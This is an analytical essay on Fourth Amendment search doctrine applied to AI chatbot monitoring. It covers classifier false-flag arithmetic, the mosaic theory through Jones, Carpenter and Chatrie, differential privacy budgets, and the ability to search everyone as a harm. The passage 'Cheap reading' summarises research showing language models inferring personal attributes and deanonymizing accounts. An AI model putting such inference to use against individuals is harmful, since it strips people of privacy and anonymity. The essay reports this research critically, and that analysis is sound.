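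The note opens with an example of a program that would fail because it leads a human to search private records without good grounds. An algorithm flags someone who has bought fertiliser and a large truck and has emailed a Lebanese address. A government agent pulls the person's bank records, purchases, browsing history and contacts, and finds a farmer who was asking an uncle for advice and who is also having an affair. Buying fertiliser is legal, and the alert fell well short of probable cause.

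Real dogs don't always meet the last condition either. Justice David Souter, dissenting in *Caballes*, called the infallible dog a legal fiction and cited a study in which dogs under test gave false positives between 12.5% and 60% of the time. The claim that a sniff reveals only contraband is true only if the dog makes no mistakes, because after a false alert the police open an innocent driver's boot and see whatever is in it.

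### Hash matches, keywords and "concerning" chats

A hash match comes closest to the ideal drug-sniffing dog, which alerts only to contraband. If the list contains fingerprints of known child abuse images, a match means the user has uploaded one of those images or something nearly identical. Some hashing methods also match slightly altered pictures, which causes occasional errors, but a reviewer still knows what the match is supposed to show.

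Matching files against a list of fingerprints reveals only contraband as long as the list covers only contraband. The software would find a banned political leaflet just as easily if its fingerprint were on the list. Critics raised this objection when Apple planned to match photos on its customers' devices. Adding a fingerprint takes seconds, much less time than retraining a detection dog. But the list can be audited by someone with access to the original files, who could check what is on it.

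A keyword search fails the contraband test even when it works perfectly. *Big Data Searches and the Future of Criminal Procedure* reports that the query in the Denver arson case returned five accounts, one of which belonged to a member of the victims' family. Looking up an address is legal, and a relative might naturally do it. Even so, the Colorado Supreme Court rejected the argument that the query was too broad. As Kerr notes, the court conceded that the place searched was technically Google's entire database, but it found the scope reasonable because the filter greatly reduced the intrusion.

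Even a short list of suspects can expose innocent people to intrusive searches. *Closed Universe Searches*, in the *California Law Review*, examines cases in which police have a handful of names, one almost certainly the culprit's and the rest there by chance. Police could identify the culprit by searching the location history or taking the DNA of everyone on the list. A court that would never allow DNA samples from all the men in a neighbourhood might allow them from three. Jane Bambauer's term "filtered dragnet" excludes such lists because it covers only scans that give police the relevant data of a suspect who is the only match. As Bambauer (2015) argues in *Other People's Papers*, filtering can give police more relevant records while showing them fewer irrelevant ones. That benefit shrinks if officers then search the complete records of everyone on the list.

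Suppose a company instructs a language model to flag any conversation that is "concerning". The company can record the exact wording of the instruction, the version of the model and the score that triggers a flag, and still not know in advance which conversations will match. The model might flag a teenager who feels suicidal, a crime novelist, an employee furious with a manager and somebody planning an attack. Most of these people have done nothing illegal, so the comparison with a drug dog fails.

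The query is also awkward for Kerr's test. The word "concerning" could refer to so many things that a reviewer learns hardly anything from the flag and has to open the conversation to find out what it means. A vague filter can therefore appear to expose very little during scanning but require a lot of human reading afterwards.

What a language model searches for is also very easy to change. Operators of a hash system need a copy of a new file before they can search for it, and a conventional classifier usually needs labelled examples and another round of training. With a language model, someone can replace "concerning" with "critical of the government" and run the new instruction over the same stored conversations that evening, and users would notice no difference.

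Ferguson's (2024) test is more useful here than Kerr's. Ferguson asks whether police are seeking otherwise secured information in an "unparticularized or overbroad manner", and one factor is whether someone has granted them arbitrary, generalised power. A police instruction to find "concerning" chats would fail that test even if it produced only three results. Like Halifax's order, it leaves the choice of targets open, and the model's behaviour then determines the targets.

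A company could write a much narrower instruction, such as to flag conversations in which the user says they intend to kill a named person within the next week. A reviewer could then check whether each flagged conversation fits that description. The model would still misread some jokes, song lyrics and fiction, and on a popular chatbot even a low error rate would produce many mistakes.

### False flags when danger is rare

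Suppose a hypothetical service has a billion conversations, of which 1,000 are dangerous. Its filter detects 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, which would be a good result for a system that has to judge what people mean. The filter finds 900 dangerous conversations and misses 100, but it also flags about a million that aren't dangerous, so fewer than one flag in a thousand is correct.

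In general, let *b* be the share of conversations that are dangerous, *d* the share of those the filter detects, and *f* the share of harmless conversations it wrongly flags. The proportion of flags that are right is *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)). In this example *b* is one in a million, so false flags far outnumber true ones unless *f* is also tiny. For half of the flags to be right, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in every 1.1 million harmless conversations.

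The same filter would do very well on a smaller and more suspicious group. If investigators ran it on 1,000 conversations, 100 of them dangerous, it would find 90 of those and wrongly flag about one other. A company's reported error rate of 0.1% therefore doesn't show how often its flags are right, because that also depends on whose conversations it scans.

These numbers show that the size of the database matters in a way Kerr's argument doesn't account for. If Google's records had included another 500 million phones in other countries, no more phones would have fallen inside the circle in *Chatrie*. But if the invented service checked another billion harmless conversations, the same filter setting would produce another million false flags. Kerr can disregard the size of the database when a filter has a sharp boundary and far-off records cannot match. When a filter wrongly flags a roughly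 constant share of what it checks, the number of innocent people it flags grows with the database. The Fifth Circuit's argument would have been stronger against such a filter than it was against a geofence.

The figures so far count conversations, and one person may have many. Someone who had 1,000 harmless conversations in a year would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag if errors were random. Errors probably would not be random, though, because novelists, nurses and security researchers often write about death, drugs and break-ins. A filter might flag the same people repeatedly and leave most others alone.

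A company can reduce the number of innocent people whose chats its staff read by putting a second automated filter between the first filter and the reviewers. The table shows the results if the second filter passes on 90% of the dangerous conversations it receives and either 1% or 30% of the false flags.

| Stage | Dangerous conversations | Harmless conversations | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
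| Before scanning | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 0.0001% |
| After the first filter | 900 | About 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| After a second filter that passes 1% of false flags | 810 | About 10,000 | 7.5% |
| After a second filter that passes 30% of false flags | 810 | About 300,000 | 0.27% |

With the better second filter, staff read about 10,000 harmless conversations instead of a million. At two minutes per conversation, the work falls from roughly 33,000 hours to 360. The person with 1,000 harmless conversations has about a 1% chance that a stranger will read one of them, but the company misses 190 dangerous conversations instead of 100.

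The 30% row may be more realistic. The second filter receives only conversations that the first filter flagged as dangerous, such as a convincing kidnapping scene from a thriller. A second filter that makes very few mistakes on ordinary conversations may make more on these, because two models trained on similar data are likely to misclassify the same scene. To learn how much a second filter helps, a company has to test it on the first filter's mistakes.

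Human reviewers can also act as the second filter, and they may be better than software at recognising fiction. But they can correct a false flag only by reading the conversation, so if they come straight after the first filter, they will read about a million harmless conversations.

### Software that acts without a human reader

Kerr's test measures a search by what it exposes to human observation. If software reads a conversation, finds nothing and discards the result, no person has learned anything, so nobody can gossip about it or use it for blackmail. A chatbot also has to process what people type to answer them, so if all machine reading counted as a search, everyone who used the service would be searched.

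Kerr's view that finding nothing excuses the software depends heavily on there being no human observer. It may seem to conflict with *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987), in which the Supreme Court held that a police officer who moved a stereo turntable slightly to read its serial number had searched it. Kerr himself quotes the Court's remark that a search is a search even if it discloses only the bottom of a turntable. The officer's trivial discovery did not excuse him, but he had looked at the turntable, whereas no person looks at what the software scans when it finds nothing.

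That made sense for dogs, because a dog can only alert. A person has to decide what to do next and will usually see the evidence first. Software can act on its own by closing or restricting an account or sending a report to the police. OpenAI says that trained staff review what its scans flag, but the technology doesn't require human review.

If a filter flags a novelist's kidnapping scene and the system closes the account at once, the author loses access to months of work because of what software found in private drafts, even though no employee has read them. Under a test that counts only human observers, the drafts were not exposed, but the author might well have preferred a human reader who could recognise a novel. If the invented service closed an account after every flag from its first filter, it would act on about a million harmless conversations to catch 900 dangerous ones.

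Exposure should therefore include what a scan reveals to a system that acts on it. This wider definition would be useless if it equated a spam filter or a chatbot's refusal with a police search. One way to separate them is to ask whether the result applies only to the message or becomes attached to the person. A refusal affects one answer, while a ban, a lasting risk score or a referral uses the content of a conversation to change how the company or the state treats its author. Spam filtering is also milder, until the provider starts lowering its rating of the sender.

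American courts have not adopted this definition, and a company's decision to close an account is not a Fourth Amendment search in any case. But the definition fits the Amendment's purpose, which the U.S. Supreme Court has said includes protecting people's security as well as their privacy. Automated punishment may leave a person's privacy largely intact, in the sense that nobody has read anything, while making them much less secure.

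Automatic referrals eventually involve a human, since a police officer opens the report. Kerr's test would count that exposure, but by then the police already have the user's name and conversation. If the invented service sent everything that passed the better of its two second filters straight to the police, they would receive about 10,800 reports, 810 of them about someone dangerous.

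## Aggregation: when many narrow queries add up to surveillance

Limiting the scope of each query does not limit how much an investigator can collect through many queries. Suppose an investigator asks an AI company for a user's conversations from one Tuesday evening and gives a good reason, then a week later asks for Wednesday's and gives another. Each request names an account, a date and a purpose, so each is a targeted query. But if the requests eventually cover every evening of the year, the investigator will have nearly everything the user typed.

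*Aggregation* means combining separately harmless facts so that they reveal something new. A pharmacy knows about a prescription, an employer about a week's absence and a bookshop about a book on grief. Someone who combines the three may learn something that none of the businesses knew and that the customer never expected anyone to find out. In *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006), a catalogue of the ways handling information can harm people, the law professor Daniel Solove classed aggregation as a way of processing information, separate from collecting it. On that view, someone can invade a person's privacy using only facts already on file.

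The *mosaic theory* applies this idea to search law, holding that a series of lawful observations can together amount to a search. *A Shattered Looking Glass*, a law review article, explains that under this theory people can reasonably expect privacy in a certain quantity of information even if they have no such expectation in any part of it.

### Twenty-eight days in a Jeep

In 2004 a narcotics task force began to suspect Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner in Washington, D.C., of running a large cocaine business. Jones kept away from the drugs, so officers tried to link him to them by tracking his movements. As Kerr recounts in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012), they obtained a warrant to install a GPS tracker on his Jeep in Washington within ten days, but installed it on the eleventh day, in Maryland. For 28 days the tracker reported the Jeep's position every seven seconds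 whenever it moved, producing more than 2,000 pages of data. The data helped show that Jones had visited a house where police later found 97 kilograms of cocaine and $850,000 in cash.

Because they could not rely on the warrant, prosecutors turned to *United States v. Knotts* (1983). Police in that case had used a radio beeper to help them follow a car for about 100 miles, and the Supreme Court held that a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in a journey that anyone could watch. In *USA v. Lawrence Maynard* (2010), named after Jones's co-defendant, the federal appeals court in Washington treated a month of tracking differently. Judge Douglas Ginsburg held that it was a search and reversed Jones's conviction.

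In *Knotts*, the Supreme Court left open whether different constitutional principles might apply to "dragnet-type law enforcement practices". The government took this to mean mass surveillance, which would not have helped Jones, a single suspect. Ginsburg pointed out that the Court was responding to a defendant's warning about round-the-clock surveillance of "any citizen". So "dragnet" there could mean collecting a great deal of information about one person, though the word more often means collecting a little about many people.

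Ginsburg took the word "mosaic" from the government's own arguments. In national security cases, officials had long withheld apparently trivial records, arguing that an informed reader could piece them together. Ginsburg also relied on a ruling that let the FBI withhold people's criminal histories from the public, even though every conviction was already on record at a courthouse.

The Supreme Court reviewed the case as *United States v. Jones* (2012). All nine justices agreed that the police had conducted a search, but the five-justice majority relied on the police physically attaching the tracker to the Jeep. The mosaic theory appeared only in separate opinions. Justice Alito, writing for four justices, thought short-term tracking acceptable but said the police had "surely" crossed the line before the end of four weeks. Justice Sotomayor asked whether people expect the government to compile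 their movements so that it can learn their politics, religion and sexual habits "more or less at will".

Those five votes became the basis of a holding in *Carpenter* (2018). The Court ruled that obtaining seven days of phone location records was a search because people reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements". It left open whether the police could obtain records for a shorter period without a warrant.

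### The argument and its weak points

The theory behind *Maynard* can be set out in five steps:

1. Watching one journey on public roads is not a search, because any passer-by could see it.
2. A record of every journey over a month reveals facts that no single journey does.
3. People reasonably expect that nobody will put such a record together.
4. When the government intrudes on a reasonable expectation of privacy, it conducts a search.
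5. Compiling the record is therefore a search, even though watching each journey was not.

The first step comes from *Knotts* and the fourth from *Katz*. Ginsburg defended the second with examples. One visit to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman, but one followed a few weeks later by a visit to a baby shop suggests that she is pregnant. Regular visits to a church or a bar reveal a habit, and a sudden absence from either can also be revealing.

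The third step is the most open to challenge. The government argued that Jones's movements were public because police could lawfully have followed him everywhere for a month. Ginsburg replied that the test is what people expect others to do in practice. For instance, the Supreme Court had held that bus passengers expect strangers to move their bags around in the overhead rack, but not to squeeze them to feel what is inside. Ginsburg considered the chance that a stranger would follow one driver for a month "essentially nil".

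The full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear *United States of America v. Antoine Jones* (2010), over dissents. Chief Judge David Sentelle objected that if a driver has no expectation of privacy in one journey, a month of journeys cannot create one: "The sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero." Sentelle conceded that a month's record might well reveal more, but argued that how much the police learn does not determine what privacy a driver is entitled to expect.

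Sentelle's sum is wrong as a description of information, because two facts that are worthless separately can be decisive together. His legal point is harder to answer, because the answer needs a reason why people may expect that their public journeys won't be combined. The Court later gave one in *Carpenter*. Before digital tracking, a long pursuit took so many officers, and cost so much, that the police rarely attempted it, and people could rely on that. But this makes the protection depend on police budgets. Once everyone knows that tracking is cheap, it is less clear what anyone can reasonably expect.

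Kerr accepts that the theory responds to a real problem but thinks courts should reject it. Courts have traditionally examined an investigation one step at a time, asking whether each step was a search. Detectives have always combined small observations until they had probable cause, and courts regarded this as good police work. Kerr argues that if the combination itself can be a search, courts need rules for deciding what to combine, and he doubts they can produce workable ones.

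One difficulty is deciding how much tracking is too much. If 28 days is too long, a court must also decide whether 14 days is, or three and a half. The number of days also doesn't measure how much information is collected. A tracker that switches on for one hour a day over 28 days might count as 28 days of surveillance or as 28 hours. A week of tracking also reveals much more about someone who drives all day than about someone who rarely drives.

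Courts would also have to decide how long a series lasts. Kerr imagines a seven-day limit in a case where police track a suspect for five days and give up, then reopen the case a few years later and track the same person for three more days. A court could add the two periods together and find a search, or treat the first as having expired.

A court must also decide which observations to add together. State investigators might follow a suspect for five days and federal investigators for another five, perhaps without knowing of each other. Or one team might use GPS for six days, phone records for three and officers on foot for one, which could count as ten days if the methods are added together or six if they aren't. An AI company's records would raise the same problem. Its safety team, an outside contractor and two police forces might each look at a few of one user's conversations without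 anyone knowing the total.

*Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014) describes a project by Renée Hutchins, Tony Jebara, Sebastian Zimmeck and a fellow computer scientist, who used machine learning to study whether the mosaic theory has a scientific basis and, if so, at what point a mosaic forms. The empirical approach is sensible, but the answer depends on the software. A better model needs less data to reach the same conclusion, so any threshold would shrink as models improve.

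### *Chatrie* and the grace period

*Carpenter* left open whether the government could obtain location records for a short period without Fourth Amendment scrutiny. In *Chatrie*, the government argued that it could, because two hours of records were too few to reveal the details of anyone's life. A single stop at a doctor's office, for example, does not show why the person went.

The U.S. Supreme Court refused to allow what it called a grace period. Two hours can include a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defence lawyer, and the police can choose the two hours when a gun show or political rally took place. More fundamentally, the majority said that an intrusion has never had to go "too far" before the Fourth Amendment applies.

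The majority then used puzzles like Kerr's against the government. If six hours of location records were unprotected, could an officer ask for 6 a.m. to noon and then for 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.? Would a state and a federal investigation each get six hours? Alito answered that *Carpenter* had made such questions unavoidable and that the majority had merely replaced them with others, since courts must now explain why location records are protected and bank records are not.

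The figures in the opinion show that time is a poor measure of how much location data a search collects. Carpenter's phone carriers logged his position about 101 times a day, or roughly 700 times in a week. Google's Location History took about 720 readings a day, so one day of it contained about as many readings as a week in *Carpenter*, and those readings were far more precise.

*Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, an analysis by the law firm Stevens & Lee, suggests that the ruling may end the mosaic theory in practice. That seems right for phone location records, because if the first two hours are already a search, courts don't need to aggregate them with anything else. Solove's website, TeachPrivacy, likewise concludes that the length of the surveillance no longer determines whether it is a search. The Court in effect followed Kerr's advice on method, which was to treat certain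 steps as searches in every case. In his brief, Kerr (2026) had urged the justices not to rely on the short duration of the data, although he thought Chatrie should probably lose on other grounds. The ruling may also explain how Brett Kavanaugh, who shared Sentelle's concern about aggregation as an appeals judge in 2010, could join the majority as a justice in 2026.

However, the theory's reasoning still appears in the majority's concern about the complete record from which the police could choose their two hours. The theory also still matters wherever the first item is unprotected. Alito noted that bank records can reveal which churches and political groups people give to and whether they have seen a psychiatrist, yet the police need no warrant for them under the Court's 1976 decision. He added that companies such as Google now run phone plans, payment systems and shopping services, and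 have reasons to combine the data. Just Security notes that *Chatrie* also leaves open whether the government may buy such information from data brokers.

Even if courts extend *Chatrie* to chatbot conversations, an investigator who asks for one evening's conversations at a time would only need a warrant for each request. Courts assess the particularity of each warrant separately, so the requirement doesn't limit how much a long series of valid warrants can collect.

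### Thirteen minus twelve

Mathematicians have studied a simpler version of the same problem. Suppose a company lets its staff see only counts, not individual conversations. Someone asks how many users in a firm's workplace account have discussed treatment for depression, and the system returns 13. The next query is for the same count without Maria, a new employee, and the system returns 12. Neither number identifies anyone, but together they show that Maria has discussed treatment for depression. A second answer of 13 would have shown that she had not.

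A rule against small groups does not help, because both queries would pass even if the company refused every count below ten. A reviewer looking at either query alone cannot find the fault either, because it lies in the difference between them. Sentelle's sum fails here because two answers that each disclose nothing about Maria together reveal everything the questioner wanted to know.

One remedy is to add random noise to each answer. If the system returns 17 the first time and 6 the second, subtraction gives 11, which is useless. But Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that if the noise is too small, someone who can ask enough counting questions can reconstruct almost an entire database.

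*Differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006), states how much protection the noise gives. Take two databases, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except for one person's records. A randomised method *M* of answering queries is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible answers,

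Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) in *S*].

Changing one person's records can make any result at most e^ε times more likely. Here ε (epsilon) is the *privacy loss*, and smaller is better. When ε is 0.1, the multiplier is about 1.11, so the system would give any answer with almost the same probability whether or not Maria discussed depression. Someone who sees the answer therefore learns very little about her.

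For a simple count, the system can achieve differential privacy by adding random noise from the Laplace distribution, with an average error of 1/ε. At ε = 0.1 the average error is 10, which is too large for a count of 13 to be useful but makes no practical difference to a count of 50,000. Differential privacy therefore lets people learn about large groups while making it hard to learn about individuals.

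Privacy losses add up across queries. If ten queries each have a privacy loss of 0.1, each has a bound of e^0.1, or about 1.11. Together the bounds multiply to e^1, or about 2.72, so the total loss is 1. Losses must accumulate in some way because a person who asks the same question 100 times and averages the answers cancels out most of the noise, reducing the typical error from more than ten to about one and a half.

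The table shows how sure a questioner could become that Maria discussed depression, starting from a guess of 50% or 1%, if every query used its full allowance against her.

| Queries at ε = 0.1 | Total ε | Bound on the likelihood ratio | Highest belief from 50% | Highest belief from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 50 | 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 60% |
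| 100 | 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

These are worst cases. Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan showed in 2010 that the total privacy loss over many queries usually grows much more slowly if one accepts a tiny chance that the guarantee fails. For 1,000 queries with a loss of 0.1 each, simple addition gives a total of 100. Their method, with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, gives about 27, which is still far too high to guarantee much privacy.

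A *query budget* is a cap on the total. With a budget of 1, the system answers ten queries at 0.1 each and then stops, however reasonable the eleventh may be. Enforcing the cap is an engineering problem, but the arithmetic is enough to give firm answers to Kerr's puzzles. The series never expires, because anyone who kept the old answers can still combine them with new ones. All queries about the same people count together, whoever asks, unless something reliably stops the questioners from sharing what they learned. A court might have good reasons to stop counting old surveillance, such as making the rule easier to follow, but it could not claim that the information had expired.

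### What epsilon does not measure

A differential privacy budget suits statistics about groups, but much of the dispute over AI monitoring is about access to individuals' conversations. When police open a suspect's chats with a warrant, they want to know about that one person. No small value of ε can describe what they learn, and adding noise would defeat the purpose. Differential privacy can limit the queries a company runs to study its users in general, but a magistrate cannot use it to decide whether a tenth request for a suspect's conversations is excessive.

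The measure also does not account for what the information is about or whether the questioner had a good reason to ask. A loss of 0.1 on a question about HIV treatment counts the same as a loss of 0.1 on a question about football.

A person can be worse off even when the guarantee holds perfectly, because it covers what her own records add to the result but not what other people's records imply about her. If a company learns from its statistics that nearly everyone who asks a certain combination of questions at 3 a.m. is depressed, it can infer that Maria is probably depressed when she asks them at that hour.

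Finally, interpreting a stated ε requires knowing whether it protects a single conversation or a person. If the two databases differ by one conversation, the total privacy loss for a user with 1,000 conversations could be 1,000 times the stated ε. A company can therefore report a smaller ε by protecting conversations instead of people.

### Cheap reading

The GPS data on Jones ran to 2,000 pages. Collecting such data had become easy by then, but interpreting it still took a lot of work. Language models have removed much of that work, and they also work on ordinary prose, which earlier methods of combining data handled badly.

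*Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) tested whether language models could infer eight personal attributes, including age, income, place of birth and relationship status, from the comments of 520 Reddit users. GPT-4, the best model tested, was right on its first guess about 85% of the time and had the right answer in its top three guesses about 95% of the time. The researchers estimated that it was 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster than human investigators. In one example, a person complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. The comment doesn't name a city, but the manoeuvre points to Melbourne.

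In that experiment, an answer counted as right if it agreed with human annotators, who could look things up but did not ask the users themselves, so some shared errors probably counted as successes. But GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result is more likely to understate than overstate what current models can do.

Models can also connect accounts that people have tried to keep apart. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka, Joshua Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model extracts identifying details from each account's text, a search finds the most similar accounts in another collection, and a model compares the best candidates and decides whether any is a match. The researchers tried to link users of the forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles, match people across Reddit film communities, and reunite two halves of the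 same Reddit user's history. At its best, the system found 68% of the true matches, and about 90% of the matches it reported were correct. At that level of accuracy, the best method without a language model found almost none of the true matches.

To check their answers, the researchers needed people they could identify. For the LinkedIn test, they used Hacker News users whose profiles referred to their other accounts. These users may do less to hide their identity than people with a reason to hide it. If the same match and error rates held for 100,000 accounts, the system would link 68,000 correctly and about 7,600 to the wrong person.

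Transcripts of conversations with an AI have already proved vulnerable to re-identification. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that its chatbot had conducted with professionals about their use of AI, 125 of them with scientists. Tianshi Li (2026) used ordinary language models with web search on 24 of the scientists' interviews and linked six to specific published works, and in some cases to a single author. The interviews carried no names, but the scientists had described their research. A rule that staff may see conversations only after the company has removed the names therefore protects people much less than it used to.

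Combining conversations allows another kind of inference. Suppose a user asks about nausea in March, folic acid two weeks later and parental leave in April. A filter that reads each conversation separately finds only routine questions about health and employment. A model that reads them together will infer a possible pregnancy, much as Ginsburg did with the gynaecologist and the baby shop. The inference may be wrong, since the user could be a pharmacist or a worried friend. The same method works across people. If eight employees of one warehouse ask about labour law on the same evening, the pattern suggests a union drive that none of them mentioned.

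The scope of a scan depends partly on how much text the model may read at once. Looking for signs of pregnancy or planned violence is a far wider search when the model has a user's whole history than when it has one message. There can be good reasons for the wider search, because a person planning an attack may spread the evidence over many chats. But a company that describes only its instruction, and not how much text the instruction applies to, leaves out much of what determines how intrusive the scan is.

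### When the analysis itself needs a justification

American law has mostly regulated how the police obtain information and left them free to analyse what they lawfully hold. Kerr notes that the mosaic theory would put that freedom in doubt, because words like "catalogue" and "aggregate" describe steps taken after collection. He asks what would follow if the government collected a great deal of information but never combined it, or combined it but never looked at the result.

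On 16 February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that laws in Hesse and Hamburg violated the right to *informational self-determination*, a constitutional right to have a say in how others use one's personal data. The laws had authorised police to run automated analysis across databases they already held. Hesse's system, hessenDATA, ran on software from the American company Palantir, and police used it thousands of times a year.

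The court found two separate problems. Police were using data for purposes other than the ones they had collected it for, which needs its own justification. The analysis was also a problem in itself, because linking records can produce knowledge about people that no single record contains. This is very close to Solove's account of aggregation. Police files also include witnesses, crime victims and people who once made a noise complaint, so the software could draw in many people who had given no cause for suspicion.

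The court allowed such analysis, but made the permissible grounds depend on how intrusive it is. Intrusiveness depends on the kinds and amounts of data and on the methods. Police need less justification to use software that only finds a name in several files than to use software that builds profiles or generates suspicions, and the court mentioned self-learning systems as a particular concern. Police may use the most intrusive forms only when there is a sufficiently specific danger to something as important as life, bodily safety or liberty. The court voided Hamburg's law immediately but let Hesse keep using its own, under restrictions, until the end of September 2023 at the latest.

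This approach avoids counting days. The legislature must specify which databases the police may join, by what methods and for which dangers, and a court can review those rules before anyone has assembled a profile. But deciding what counts as "intrusive" still takes a good deal of judgment, and a new model can make a familiar method more revealing without any change in the law. The approach also does little to address a slow series of small manual queries, each of which would count as only mildly intrusive.

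### The dispute over bought data

In early 2026, aggregation became a point of contention between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic supplied its AI model Claude to the Department on terms that excluded fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of people in the United States. The Department wanted the terms to permit "all lawful purposes".

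The Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on 26 February that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, and that it would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. He gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. the next day to accept the terms. Later on 26 February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused them in a statement that explained the surveillance exclusion. Amodei said the company supported lawful foreign intelligence work. But under current law, he said, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and powerful AI can assemble these scattered, individually harmless data into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. He argued that where such surveillance is legal, it is because the law has not caught up. The talks failed,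 the Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

The two statements can both be true. Parnell's claim that mass surveillance is illegal holds if the term means intercepting people's calls and messages without authority. Amodei was describing a series of lawful purchases, followed by an analysis that American law hardly regulates. A contract that allowed every lawful purpose would probably have permitted that combination, whatever the Department intended to do.

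The Department had a reasonable argument that elected officials and courts should set the limits of government surveillance, rather than a supplier's terms of service. Amodei's answer depends on whether the law really has a gap, and the evidence favours Anthropic on this point. Four months later, *Chatrie* still did not settle whether the police could buy a year of location records from a broker and have a model read them.

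## Whether the ability to search everyone is itself a harm

The Defense Department said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, but Anthropic still wanted the contract to rule it out. Arguments about dragnet capability often take this form. If an agency holds everyone's records but has run only narrow, well-justified queries, its defenders can say that nobody has grounds for complaint. Its critics reply that the people it never searched have also lost something, because the agency could have searched them.

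### The "virtual panopticon"

In *Chatrie*, the majority of the U.S. Supreme Court was more concerned about how much the police could have obtained than about the small amount they did obtain, which the government had stressed. Because officials could search a record of all a phone user's movements, the government had "a virtual panopticon with which to scrutinize its citizens' activities". The majority thought that choosing the most useful two hours with hindsight helped the police more than it restrained them.

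The philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed the panopticon, a type of prison, in the late eighteenth century. An inspector in a central tower could see into any of the surrounding cells, and the prisoners could not tell when he was looking.

Police once had to decide whom to follow before they started. With stored location records, they can wait until a crime has happened, and the suspect's phone will already have tracked him. *Chatrie* applies the same point to places, since the records already cover any crime scene, protest or private home that later interests the police. Desai (2014), in *Constitutional Limits on Surveillance*, shows how this undermines the older rules. To track a car for the next 20 days, the FBI would get a warrant and obey its limits, but it could instead wait 20 days and ask a business for the same information with almost no legal process. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* have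 since stopped police from doing this with phone location records, but they can still do it with unprotected records.

The comparison with Bentham's prison is imperfect. His prisoners behaved because they knew about the tower, but most of Google's users, as the Court noted, did not know that police could obtain their location records this way. The holding also does not go as far as the comparison suggests, since the Court did not say that the government had searched the other 500 million users merely because it could demand their data.

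Justice Alito, dissenting, would have considered only what the police requested: whether Chatrie had been near the credit union, and where he went in the hour before and the hour after. The majority answered that officers cannot know in advance what they will find. At oral argument, the government had conceded that tracking someone into a home for two hours would probably be a search, but added that Chatrie had not gone home. The majority found this odd, because whether surveillance is a search has to be settled when it begins. The majority's reasoning makes capability relevant to judging a query, but does not show that capability does any harm when no one runs a query.

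### Living at someone else's discretion

Republican political theory offers an argument that the ability to search everyone is a harm even if nobody ever runs a query. The philosopher Philip Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner revived this tradition, which has roots in ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. Its standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. If freedom means only that nobody interferes, this slave is free. Republicans say he is unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked and the slave has to stay on good terms with him. Pettit calls this *domination*.

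In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American electronic intelligence agency, leaked documents about its surveillance programmes. Skinner argued soon afterwards that such surveillance takes away people's liberty even if nobody reads their emails, because someone has the power to read them. The argument runs as follows:

1. A person is unfree to the extent that someone else can interfere in their life at will.
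2. Opening a person's private records is a form of interference.
3. An official with dragnet capability and no effective check can open anyone's records at will.
4. Everyone in the database is therefore less free, even if the official never opens a record.

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject the first step. They think the probability of interference is what reduces freedom, so a master who will almost certainly leave the slave alone takes away less freedom than republicans claim. On their view, a database reduces people's freedom only in proportion to the chance that someone will misuse it. Republicans reply that a person who depends on another's good character has no protection if that character changes. This reply is persuasive when applied to governments, because a database can easily outlast the officials who promised to use it well.

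The words "at will" in the third step also matter. Pettit accepts state power, and he does not count power as domination if the people subject to it effectively control it. An investigator who needs a judge's permission, leaves a log of every query and risks prosecution for a false one cannot search at will, even if the software allows it. The republican argument therefore supports strong checks more clearly than it supports deleting the records. It also explains why a company's promise not to look is a weak check if the company can rewrite the promise.

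The argument that the ability to search everyone is itself a harm has some basis in the Fourth Amendment, which protects a right "to be secure" against unreasonable searches. According to Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Luke Milligan thinks these words can include freedom from the fear of such searches.

American courts have mostly refused to hear complaints of this kind. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), people challenged the Army's gathering of data on civilians, and the Supreme Court held that they could not sue over a subjective "chill" on their speech without evidence of a specific harm, present or threatened. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), decided a few months before Snowden's leaks, the Court relied on *Laird* to dismiss a challenge to NSA surveillance. The law professor Neil Richards calls the result a "brutal paradox", because people must prove that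 secret surveillance harmed them when only the government knows whom it watched.

### What people avoid when they think someone is watching

A *chilling effect* occurs when people avoid something lawful because they fear the consequences. If dragnet capability has this effect, it harms people whose records nobody opens. The effect is hard to measure because researchers must estimate what people would otherwise have done.

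Marthews and Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, used Google Trends data to compare searches before and after Snowden's leaks. They looked at 282 search terms, scored for sensitivity by independent raters, in eleven countries. After the leaks, people searched less for terms that they thought might get them into trouble with the American government. Penney puts the fall at about 5%. Google Trends reports relative popularity, not the number of searches, so the data cannot show how many people changed their behaviour. In a note published by Wittes (2014), Tucker acknowledged many possible reasons to expect no effect.

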